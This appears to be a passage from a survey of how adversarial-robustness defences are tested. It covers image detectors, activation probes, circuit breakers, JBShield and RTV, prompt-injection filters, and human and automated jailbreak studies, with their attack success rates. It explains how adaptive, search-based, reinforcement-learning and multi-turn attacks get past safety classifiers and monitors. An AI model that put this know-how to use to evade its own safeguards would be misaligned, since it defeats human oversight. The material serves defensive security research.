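One detector, much like a modern probe, was a second network that read activations from inside the classifier. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. When they attacked the classifier and detector together, fooling both required an average change only 34% larger than fooling the classifier alone.

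Another detector modelled the usual pattern of activations in the last hidden layer and flagged images whose activations were unlikely under that model. On CIFAR-10, the attack images had more typical activations than the originals 80% of the time, although the attacker had not tried to make them typical. Unusual activations may be a side effect of particular attacks rather than a necessary feature of adversarial images.

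A third detector nearly passed a white-box test. It ran the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off, and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to a loss whose values varied too widely for their optimiser. After they rewrote the loss, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector was still the most effective of the ten defences, because evading it on CIFAR-10 required changes about five times larger. But a tester who had stopped after the first attack would have greatly overestimated it.

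### The honeypot defence

A later defence set a trap for attackers. During training, its developers planted a backdoor in the image classifier, a pattern that reliably causes a particular mistake. They expected attacks to drift towards this easy mistake and so to produce activations resembling those of backdoored images. The detector stored the average activation for backdoored images as a signature φ and rejected an image x when

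cos(h(x), φ) > τ

where h(x) is the image's activation and τ the threshold. The developers reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, which could make changes 6.3 times larger than the usual limit.

In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) began with a loss that the defence's developers had already tried, a weighted sum of one term for fooling the classifier and another for avoiding the detector. Attacking with this loss reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46 within the original limit on changes to the input. Carlini couldn't explain why the same loss had failed for the developers, so their result evidently depended on details of how they ran the attack.

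A successful image must stay within the limit, fool the classifier and avoid the detector. The weighted sum could still improve when one term went far beyond what was needed and the other was neglected. Carlini therefore revised the attack to treat these requirements as separate conditions. The AUC fell to 0.02, meaning the detector nearly always scored ordinary images as more suspicious than attack images. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught none of the attacks.

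The process took two and a half hours, from first reading the code to the final result, and Carlini published a screen recording of it. The defence also failed against an attacker who had the classifier but not the signature. The break was partial because the developers responded by adding randomness and more layers to the detector, and he didn't test that version.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

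Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial images and classifying them correctly are closely related problems. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier. Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε around an image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x.

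Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an input. The classifier receives an altered image x̂, which is within ε/2 of the original x, and works as follows.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label for that image.

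The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust at distance ε and has accepted the image, so the label must be correct.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. The title includes "nearly" because the distance is halved and because searching every nearby image takes too much computation to be practical for a neural network.

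Tramèr argues that a classifier nobody can run would still be a breakthrough, because the construction needs no additional training data and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. Researchers don't know how to make a classifier more robust by letting it run for longer, so a detector that implied a far better classifier would be surprising. He accepts that this is a judgement based on current evidence and not part of the proof.

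He then applied the result to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. One was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best real one achieved 30%. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks. One team had used adaptive attacks, but on handwritten digits it allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace one digit with another, so the team's attack must have missed changes that would have worked.

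The theorem doesn't carry over directly to language models. It requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that two changes made in sequence can't move an input farther than the sum of their sizes. Tramèr notes that even attacks that stick a patch onto an image lack such a measure, and jailbreak tests usually set no limit on how far a prompt may differ from the original request. The image detectors look for signs of tampering, which a better attack can avoid leaving, while a harmfulness probe looks for harmful content, which the attacker needs the model to produce. Such probes may therefore be harder to evade, but only adaptive tests can show whether they are.

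### Harmfulness probes and circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with probes trained on the same harmful and harmless text. They tried a linear probe and an MLP probe, a small neural network with two hidden layers. The probes read the activations for every token of the answer, at layer 16 in Mistral and at the last layer in Llama-3. If a probe flagged any token, the system stopped and replaced the answer with a refusal.

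To make the comparison fair, they set the probes' thresholds so that the refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, roughly matched that of the circuit-breaker model. On Mistral, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.6% with either probe and to 3.4% with circuit breakers. On Llama-3, it rose from 2.2% to 6.2% with all three defences. These are the success rates on Mistral in per cent, counting only harmful answers that got past the probe.

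| Attack | No probe | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.6 | 12.5 |
| Manual jailbreaks | 77.4 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 27.5 | 26.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 16.3 | 13.0 |
| Average | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 |

Circuit breakers averaged 11.2% on the same attacks. On Llama-3, the average fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with the linear probe, 6.8% with the MLP probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers.

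Zou and colleagues stress that the attacker was unaware of the probe, and warn that adversarial attacks can generally defeat probes easily. The table therefore shows how well the probes recognise harmful text when the attacker is not trying to evade them. Zou and colleagues credit the good results to monitoring the whole answer instead of just the prompt.

The results are mixed even on that question. With no attack, the model gave 57.8 harmful answers per hundred requests, and the linear probe missed 16.6 of them, or 29%. For manual jailbreaks it missed only about 10%. The plain requests weren't designed to evade the probe, so it must have failed to recognise some kinds of harmful answer. The embedding figures of 16.3% and 13.0% are weak evidence because Schwinn and Geisler later showed that the attack behind them was poorly optimised.

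### JBShield, RTV and a second adaptive test

JBShield computes two scores from a prompt's activations, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags the prompt if both exceed their thresholds. A second component, JBShield-M, steers the activations when it detects either signal. The developers reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B under adaptive GCG attacks, but didn't describe the attacks' loss function in detail.

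In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) repeated the adaptive test on the same model. Their attacker had the model's weights, activations and gradients, along with the detector's directions, thresholds and calibration data. The attacker could add tokens to the end of a harmful request but couldn't alter the model or the detector. Each request was given 600 optimisation steps. An attempt counted as a success only if the detector didn't flag the prompt and a judge model found the output unsafe.

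Two of their preliminary attacks would have looked strong to a tester who measured only one of the two conditions in the joint criterion. One produced candidate prompts for 98 of 100 requests, but JBShield caught nearly all of them and the success rate was 6.1%. The other avoided detection on all 100 requests but obtained no harmful answers.

The final attack had success rates between 40.6% and 53.4% in five configurations, with an average of 46.2%. Derya and Sunar calculated these rates as shares of the candidate prompts, which leaves out requests for which the search found no candidate. In the best configuration, for example, the attack succeeded on 53.4% of 88 candidates, which is 47 of the 100 requests. Across all requests, the attack succeeded on 37% to 47%, depending on the configuration, with an average of about 43%.

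Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each type didn't solve the problem, since the rate stayed between 43.6% and 64.1% of candidates. JBShield-M lowered it to 23.5–30.7% in the five main configurations.

Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list f of 15 numbers. It compares them with the usual values for a group of known prompts using the Mahalanobis distance

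d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where μ is the group's average and Σ records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. With a single number, this is the distance from the average divided by the typical spread. A deviation of 0.1 counts as 5 if the spread is 0.02, but only as 0.5 if the spread is 0.2.

RTV computes this distance to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of plainly harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is far from both. It is meant to let plainly harmful requests through, on the assumption that the model will refuse them. Calibrating RTV requires no examples of jailbreaks.

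On 164 prompts left over from the attack on JBShield, RTV had an AUC of 0.99. It caught all 164 at a false-positive rate of 5% and 133 of them (81.1%) at 1%. This was a static test for RTV, because the attacker had made the prompts to beat JBShield. On nine standard jailbreak methods, using the 5% threshold, RTV caught every prompt from five methods, but only 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR. JBShield caught 97% of the AutoDAN prompts and 77% of the PAIR prompts, but it had been given examples of the attacks it was meant to detect.

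In the second adaptive test, the attacker also knew everything about RTV, including its threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar argue that the attacker's two aims conflict, because the changes that stop the model refusing also make the prompt look unusual to RTV.

The result is encouraging, but Derya and Sunar were testing their own defence, RTV, and used only one model and one family of attacks. The average search used 514.5 of its 600 steps, so allowing more steps might produce more successes, although the successful searches needed only 181 on average. Derya and Sunar leave embedding-space attacks to future work. Testing these would take little compute and would show whether the conflict persists when the attacker isn't restricted to real tokens. The 7% also applies to a detector that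 wrongly flags about one ordinary prompt in 20. Derya and Sunar don't report an adaptive result at the 1% threshold, where RTV already missed almost a fifth of the static attacks.

The PAIR result suggests that 7% isn't the worst case. Zou and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 18.7% of requests to the undefended Llama-3. If RTV missed 42% of those successes, PAIR would succeed on about 8% of requests without using any information about the detector. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different prompts and judges, but a black-box attack doing as well as a white-box one is a well-known sign that the white-box attack is weak.

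*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* similarly reports that probes and outlier detectors with near-perfect recall on static tests can lose it on adaptive tests, though some designs lose less than others.

### How Anthropic tested probes with human attackers

Companies that run probes on hosted models face attackers who can send only text. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic developed a system that monitors exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens the exchanges, and a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier model judges those the screening probe flags. When run on real traffic without blocking anything, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system without probes.

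Anthropic asked people to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Language models wrote a marking scheme for each question and scored the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Participants attacked the complete running system, so only answers that got past the detectors could earn marks.

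Grading the detail matters because getting past a detector can make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two jailbreaks that worked against the older system. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% when answering through the jailbreaks.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the system with probes. It also had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query of any system Anthropic tested. This is stronger evidence than a test on a fixed set of old prompts, because people can change their approach when an attempt fails. But its strength depends on who took part and how hard they tried. Participants had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier two-stage system without probes, in 569,000 queries. Experts working outside the bounty programme then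 found several, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Comparisons between systems are also uncertain because vulnerabilities were rare. Participants found 13 in 695,000 queries to the oldest system and 5 in 569,000 to the two-stage system. Chance could explain much of that difference, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty rules between the two tests.

The human tests provide little evidence about the probe on its own. Cunningham and colleagues used static jailbreak data to compare probes with small classifier models, and found them about equally robust. An attacker facing the complete system may also have to get past the second stage, but an exchange that the first probe fails to flag never reaches that stage, so the probe's misses limit what the system can catch.

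### How Google DeepMind tested probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. False positives are hard to avoid here because legitimate security work can look very similar. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

In one test, the team applied a list of known jailbreaks to harmful prompts. In another, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request as part of a story. Rewriting can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which the detector should not flag, so they used an automated judge to check that the model's response was harmful. The table gives the results for the probe they selected and three alternatives. The MultiMax probe relies on the highest-scoring tokens in a prompt instead of an average.

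| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% | 1.23% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 70.48% | 47.56% | 11.41% | 0.5% |
| One version of MultiMax | 0.8% | 3.94% | 17.45% | 43.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% | 0.7% |

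The MultiMax probe missed clearly fewer attacks than the other probes, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe missed very few known jailbreaks but more than two in five of the rewritten attacks, so a tester who had only the known jailbreaks would have thought it far more reliable than it was.

In the set that Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming", Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once, without learning whether the probe had flagged it, so the attacks were not adaptive in the sense of being designed around the defence. The team had first built a version that gave the attacking model feedback and let it try again, but dropped it because it did little better. Feedback may be of little use against these probes, or this attacker may have used it poorly. The probe missed 42% of the attacks made without feedback, which fits the team's own caution about adaptive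 attacks. They suggest combining probes with measures that look at a user's behaviour as a whole, not only at individual prompts.

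## Attacks in ordinary text: search, reinforcement learning and people

Users of a hosted model can send only text, so a company that runs one needs to know how well its defences withstand text attacks. Researchers first used gradients to search for such attacks, a method that had worked well on image classifiers. Attacks that use no gradients have since done much better, and in 2025 one reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers.

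### Why gradients help less with text

Tokens are discrete, so GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, can use gradients only to suggest token swaps and must run the model to test each one. Nasr and colleagues report that it usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a 20-token suffix. They consider current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

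Like the embedding attack, GCG optimises only for a target phrase in which the model agrees to help. A defence might block that phrase but still let the model give a harmful answer that begins differently.

Thompson and Sklar of Confirm Labs tested the circuit-breaker models within days of their release. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024), they wrote that every attack in the original paper had tried to force a particular phrase. That is true of GCG and the embedding attack, but Zou and colleagues also used translated requests and jailbreaks written by people. Thompson and Sklar tried other target phrases and reported that the model was moderately vulnerable to them.

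A reader objected that Thompson and Sklar had chosen the phrase on one request and then tested it on the same request. One of the two replied that it was only the fourth phrase he had tried, and another reader argued that a single case can be informative when the worst case is what counts. But GCG had already succeeded occasionally against circuit breakers, so one more success can't show how often a better phrase would help. Thompson and Sklar also ran a white-box attack that targeted internal activations instead of a phrase, and found that it broke the model easily, even when they required the prompt to be fluent.

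### When an attack without gradients does better

Random search is the simplest alternative to GCG. The attacker changes part of the suffix at random, keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to start its answer with the desired words, and repeats. The attacker needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) combined random search with a prompt template, which they sometimes adapted to the model under test. With GPT-4 as the judge, they reached a 100% attack success rate on 12 models, including R2D2, which had resisted GCG well in Zou and colleagues' tests.

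Gradient-free attacks are worth running even when the tester has the weights, because a flat or misleading gradient can't affect them. If one beats a white-box attack, the white-box attack must have missed inputs that would have worked. For image classifiers, this was a sign of gradient masking.

With text, however, gradient masking is only one possible cause. GCG can only add tokens, while other attacks can rewrite the whole request, and searching over tokens is hard even on undefended models. Running both attacks on the undefended model helps to tell these causes apart.

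In Zou and colleagues' own figures, the gradient attack GCG beat PAIR, which rewrites the request, on the undefended Llama-3 and Mistral, but PAIR did better on both once they had circuit breakers. Circuit breakers hindered GCG far more than PAIR, as one would expect if they were masking gradients. Another possibility is that rewritten requests produce activations less like those in the circuit-breaker training data.

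### Twelve defences and a common loop

Nasr and colleagues released their re-test of 12 defences in October 2025, and it later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer-security conference. They treat four families of attack as versions of the same loop:

1. Propose some candidate prompts.
2. Score them by running them on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the prompts, or the process that writes them, and start again.

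Attackers can use gradients to propose new tokens, reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better prompts, or search, in which a language model varies the best prompts so far. Human attackers use their own judgement. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence can't count as robust if it fails against any one of these methods.

One attack on circuit breakers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompts. The attacking model had no safety training and was given the part of the circuit-breaker paper that explains the method. It had 32 sessions for each request, with five rounds per session. In each round, it wrote a prompt, then received the defended model's answer and a score. Training made it more likely to write prompts like those from sessions that scored above average. For example, if four sessions scored 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, training would favour only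 the last, because the average is 0.3.

The score combined the probability of a target phrase with the verdict of HarmBench's judge, so the attack needed the model's output probabilities but no gradients. The attack reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench. An attacker trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to produce attacks that the judge wrongly marks as successful, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand.

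They give no matching figure for the undefended model and chose not to study how hard each defence is to break. The result therefore shows that circuit breakers don't stop a well-resourced attacker, but not how much harder they make the attack.

Circuit breakers were the only activation-level defence among the twelve. Most of the others protect agents against prompt injection. The table gives the result of the strongest automated attack on each.

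| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Reroutes harmful activations | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Search | 96% |
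| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Search | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

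Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. The model behind the defence also matters. The figures for the text filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence, compared with 75% when there was no defence.

### Whether circuit breakers are training against known attacks

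Nasr and colleagues classify circuit breakers as training against existing attacks. They say the defences in this group generate adversarial examples and train the model on them, in the hope that the protection will extend to new attacks. But Zou and colleagues, who introduced circuit breakers, call the method attack-agnostic and contrast it with defences that "target specific attack methods", such as adversarial training.

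Zou and colleagues describe the training data more accurately than Nasr and colleagues do, since nobody ran jailbreaks to produce the Circuit Breaker Set. But Nasr and colleagues' underlying criticism applies whether or not the data contains attacks. They argue that training on any fixed set fails once an attacker adapts, and that meaningful robustness has come only from training that searches for new attacks as the model changes, which circuit-breaker training doesn't do.

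The label "attack-agnostic" also affects how people test circuit breakers. A team at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, accepted the label and chose circuit breakers for its study partly for that reason. The team left out defences trained against one particular attack, to avoid rewarding them for overfitting to it.

### Text filters

Four of the twelve defences are text filters, separate classifiers that check a model's input or output. Three are small language models that their developers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product. In these tests, the search attack received each filter's classification and confidence score after every attempt, which is more feedback than most services would give.

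With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard stopped all the benchmark's static attacks, but the search succeeded in 71% of cases. PIGuard was the hardest of the four filters to beat, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Stacking several filters didn't solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

They explain that many of the successful injections looked like ordinary workplace instructions. A filter that reads such text out of context can't flag it without also flagging a lot of harmless text. This explanation applies less directly to a probe inside the agent, because the activations it reads also reflect the user's request. None of the twelve defences used a probe, so the filter results are only indirect evidence of how well one would work.

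### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to read and could learn from each failure by watching the agent's reasoning and actions. The organisers didn't tell them that a defence might be in place, so they weren't defence-aware in the usual sense.

People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per combination, and at least one person succeeded on each. All 29 involved prompt injection and none used circuit breakers, so the figures are not direct evidence about activation-level defences.

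The gap between 69% and 100% also overstates how well individual people did. Up to a few hundred people attempted each combination, while the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 combinations, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped the search considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

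A crowd of attackers can break a defence that still stops most of their attempts. In one challenge using Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against MELON, compared with 11.1% when there was no defence. An operator who can block users after repeated attempts might find such a defence worthwhile, even though it counts as broken in the comparison above.

### Jailbreaks spread over a conversation

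People had already got past circuit breakers in 2024, in the Scale AI study *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Li, Han and colleagues argued that standard tests left out conversations with more than one user message, which ordinary users have all the time. They hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat window. The testers couldn't see the model's internals or output probabilities, and they couldn't write the start of its answer.

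The team used 240 requests from HarmBench. A tester had 30 minutes to obtain a harmful answer. If the answer was only partly harmful, a second tester started afresh. A reviewer then checked any full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried and another reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o then judged the approved answers and could only remove successes, which made the count conservative.

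For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks that each sent a single message. In the pooled figure, a request counts as a success if any of the six attacks worked on it. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | People | Best automated attack | Six attacks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse partway through an answer | 87.9 | 35.0 | 68.3 |

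The fourth defence was Cygnet, a closed model from Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breaking. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for text attacks, but the testers reached 70.4%.

A test limited to one message would have missed about 92% of the successful conversations, because they needed more than one turn. An attacker can spread harmful intent over several messages, each of which looks harmless on its own. Li and colleagues suggest that training contributes to the weakness, because developers often teach refusal on short exchanges with a single request.

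Several testers said that the circuit-breaker model seemed to break down in response to particular words more than to harmful meaning. If they were right, the training had tied the breakdown partly to the wording of harmful text. But the argument that circuit breakers work regardless of the attack assumes that they respond to the text's meaning.

The study can't separate the effect of having several turns from the effect of having people write the prompts, because it never limited the testers to one message. Circuit breakers had the lowest human success rate of the four defences, but how much they helped is unclear because the study has no figure for people attacking the undefended Llama-3. The time limit probably kept the rate down too. A successful attack on circuit breakers took 13.9 minutes on average, and a real attacker could spend days on one request.

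The automated results were a poor guide to how the defences would rank against people. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training were less than two points apart in the pooled test but almost 24 apart against human attackers. Cygnet had looked stronger than the open circuit-breaker model in its developers' tests, but the human attackers broke it more often.

People also did better than automated attacks against RMU, which trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous material so that the model appears to have forgotten it. Li and colleagues tested RMU on 43 questions about biology that could have dangerous uses. Human testers recovered answers to 51.2% of the questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined. The testers had no background in biosecurity, but they could choose their questions and had 240 hours in total.

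An automated attacker can also benefit from several rounds. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The success rate was between 0% and 1% on the first attempt, and between 8.3% and 19.0% with 15 rounds, in which the attacker saw earlier responses and could change its approach. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so each round was a separate single-message attack, not a turn in a conversation.

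Repetition alone could account for much of that increase. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in n = 15 attempts is already 14%. To show that the attacker learned from the responses, a tester would need to compare it with one that makes 15 attempts without seeing the responses. The benchmark does show that using different attackers helps, since three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone.

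### Whether one standard attack could test every defence

Image classifier researchers have AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning, so developers can test different defences in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues found that it isn't infallible, but a developer who runs it can't easily claim robustness on the basis of a badly tuned attack.

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), propose an equivalent for language models called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization, or IHO. It trains an attacking model to write prompts of up to 32 tokens. The attacker sends its prompts to the defended system, and StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1. Training then makes the attacker favour the prompts with the highest scores over those with the lowest, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to maximise

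average over requests b of E[h(b, y)]

where y is the system's answer and h is the score. This comes closer to what a tester wants to measure than the probability of a target phrase does. No gradient passes through the defended system, so the defence has none to mask, and the system can include filters and other parts that have no useful derivative.

For each target, Limbach and colleagues trained one attacker on 60 requests and also tested it on 40 new ones. An attack succeeded if any of 512 attempts scored above 0.8. The detector in the table is PolyGuard, which reads the text of prompts and answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

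| Target | GCG, training requests | Best rival, training requests | IHO, training requests | Best rival, new requests | IHO, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53 | 73 | 73 | 72 | 80 |
| With circuit breakers | 0 | 32 | 62 | 25 | 72 |
| With circuit breakers and detector | – | 13 | 35 | 20 | 57 |
| With latent adversarial training | 10 | 22 | 55 | 38 | 45 |

These results include a comparison with an undefended model, which Nasr and colleagues' test lacked. Circuit breakers cut the success rate on the training requests from 73% to 32% when measured by the best rival attack on each target, but only from 73% to 62% when measured by IHO. A tester relying on GCG would have reported perfect protection. On the undefended model, GCG also did worse than the best gradient-free attack, but by much less, which again suggests that circuit breakers interfere with gradient attacks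 in particular.

Adding the detector reduced IHO's success rate by more than circuit breakers had, although the combination still failed on more than half of the new requests. Because PolyGuard takes text as input, this result doesn't show how well circuit breakers would work with an activation probe. Latent adversarial training, which does search for new disturbances as the model changes, failed on fewer of the new requests than circuit breakers did, though IHO still succeeded on nearly half. This gives some support to Nasr and colleagues' view of fixed training sets.

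The comparison between attacks is not entirely even, because the shared limit of 512 attempts excludes both GCG's long search and the six cycles of 15,360 prompts used to train the IHO attacker. Part of IHO's lead may also come from the choice of judge. On new requests against circuit breakers, IHO scored 72% under StrongREJECT, while the same kind of attacker without this training scored 25%. Under HarmBench's judge, which was not used in training, the scores were 60% and 50%. Human labels lowered the estimates for circuit breakers but still showed a clear improvement from training.

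IHO's success also depends on the model that writes the prompts. When Limbach and colleagues used the same training to improve PAIR, its success rate rose on every model they tried except the one with circuit breakers, where it fell. They suspect the attacker had learned to ask for milder things that scored moderately well. Anyone who tested only with the trained version of PAIR might have concluded that circuit breakers were unusually robust.

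The team also tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a hosted commercial model whose operator doesn't disclose how its detector works. With 128 attempts per request, IHO succeeded on 85.0% of requests after training on that model, and on 92.5% after training on a different one. The best competing method reached 27.5%. The team had first considered OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant. A hosted service has many chances to notice an attack that needs many thousands of queries.

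Limbach and colleagues call IHO an "adapting" attack because it adjusts itself to the target's answers. They distinguish it from adaptive attacks, which a person designs for a particular defence and which they consider too laborious for routine use. IHO still needs new training when the target's robustness is very different from that of the model it was trained on. An attacker trained on a weakly defended model did poorly against strongly defended ones, and vice versa.

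Nasr and colleagues doubt that any automated attack can replace one designed for the defence being tested. They think testing language models is more like computer security, where experts write attacks for particular systems, than image classification, where a simple algorithm usually works. In their view, surviving an automated attack is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and developers shouldn't design defences specifically to beat such attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers.

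The results for MELON give a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing how the defence works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no information about MELON, and in 95% when it had a description of how MELON works. The uninformed search was enough to show that MELON fails, but it missed about a fifth of the cases in which the informed search succeeded.

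## Deciding what counts as a broken defence

Schwinn and Geisler's success rate against the protected Llama-3 rose from 51.7% to 100% when they counted an attack as successful if any of 20 outputs was harmful, instead of judging only one output. Both figures are correct, but they measure success differently. The number of outputs judged is one of several choices that can change a defence's score this much.

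### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance that at least one of k = 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A tester who allows one attempt per request would therefore report that the defence stops 95% of attacks, while a tester who allows 20 would report that it fails on most requests.

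In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found published comparisons that mix the two rules. In one, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model and GCG on 31%, but they drew 392 outputs per request for their own method and one for GCG. With 392 attempts, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

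Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, with output randomness set high. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in a study by Chu and colleagues had scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, though that study used a different judge. A defence that looks strong when tested with one output per request may therefore fail against a user who repeats the request.

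The formula assumes that every request has the same p. If half the requests have p = 0.1 and the other half can never succeed, the average is still 0.05, but 20 attempts succeed on 44% of requests instead of 64%. A tester therefore can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the average success rate for one.

Measuring it directly is safer. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. They succeeded on 52% of requests to the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3, compared with 94% for an undefended Llama model of similar size. For text attacks, they fitted a power law, a curve that keeps rising ever more slowly, to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the rate follows a clean power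 law, so predictions for much larger numbers of attempts are less certain.

The attempts also have to differ. If the prompt is fixed and the model always picks its most probable next token, all 20 attempts produce the same output. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts.

Outputs from different steps of one attack aren't independent, even though they differ. Each step of an embedding attack starts from the vectors the previous step produced, so outputs five steps apart come from similar inputs. If the search gets stuck, the outputs tend to fail together, and if it makes progress, later outputs are more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

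The formula can be misleading here, as results in *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) show. The search in that paper keeps the 25 highest-scoring prompts it finds for each request. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top prompt succeeded on 66.0% of requests, and taking the best of all 25 raised this to 80.4%. Twenty-five independent attempts, each with a 66% chance, would have succeeded on practically every request. The shortfall arises partly because similar prompts fail together and partly because some requests are harder than others.

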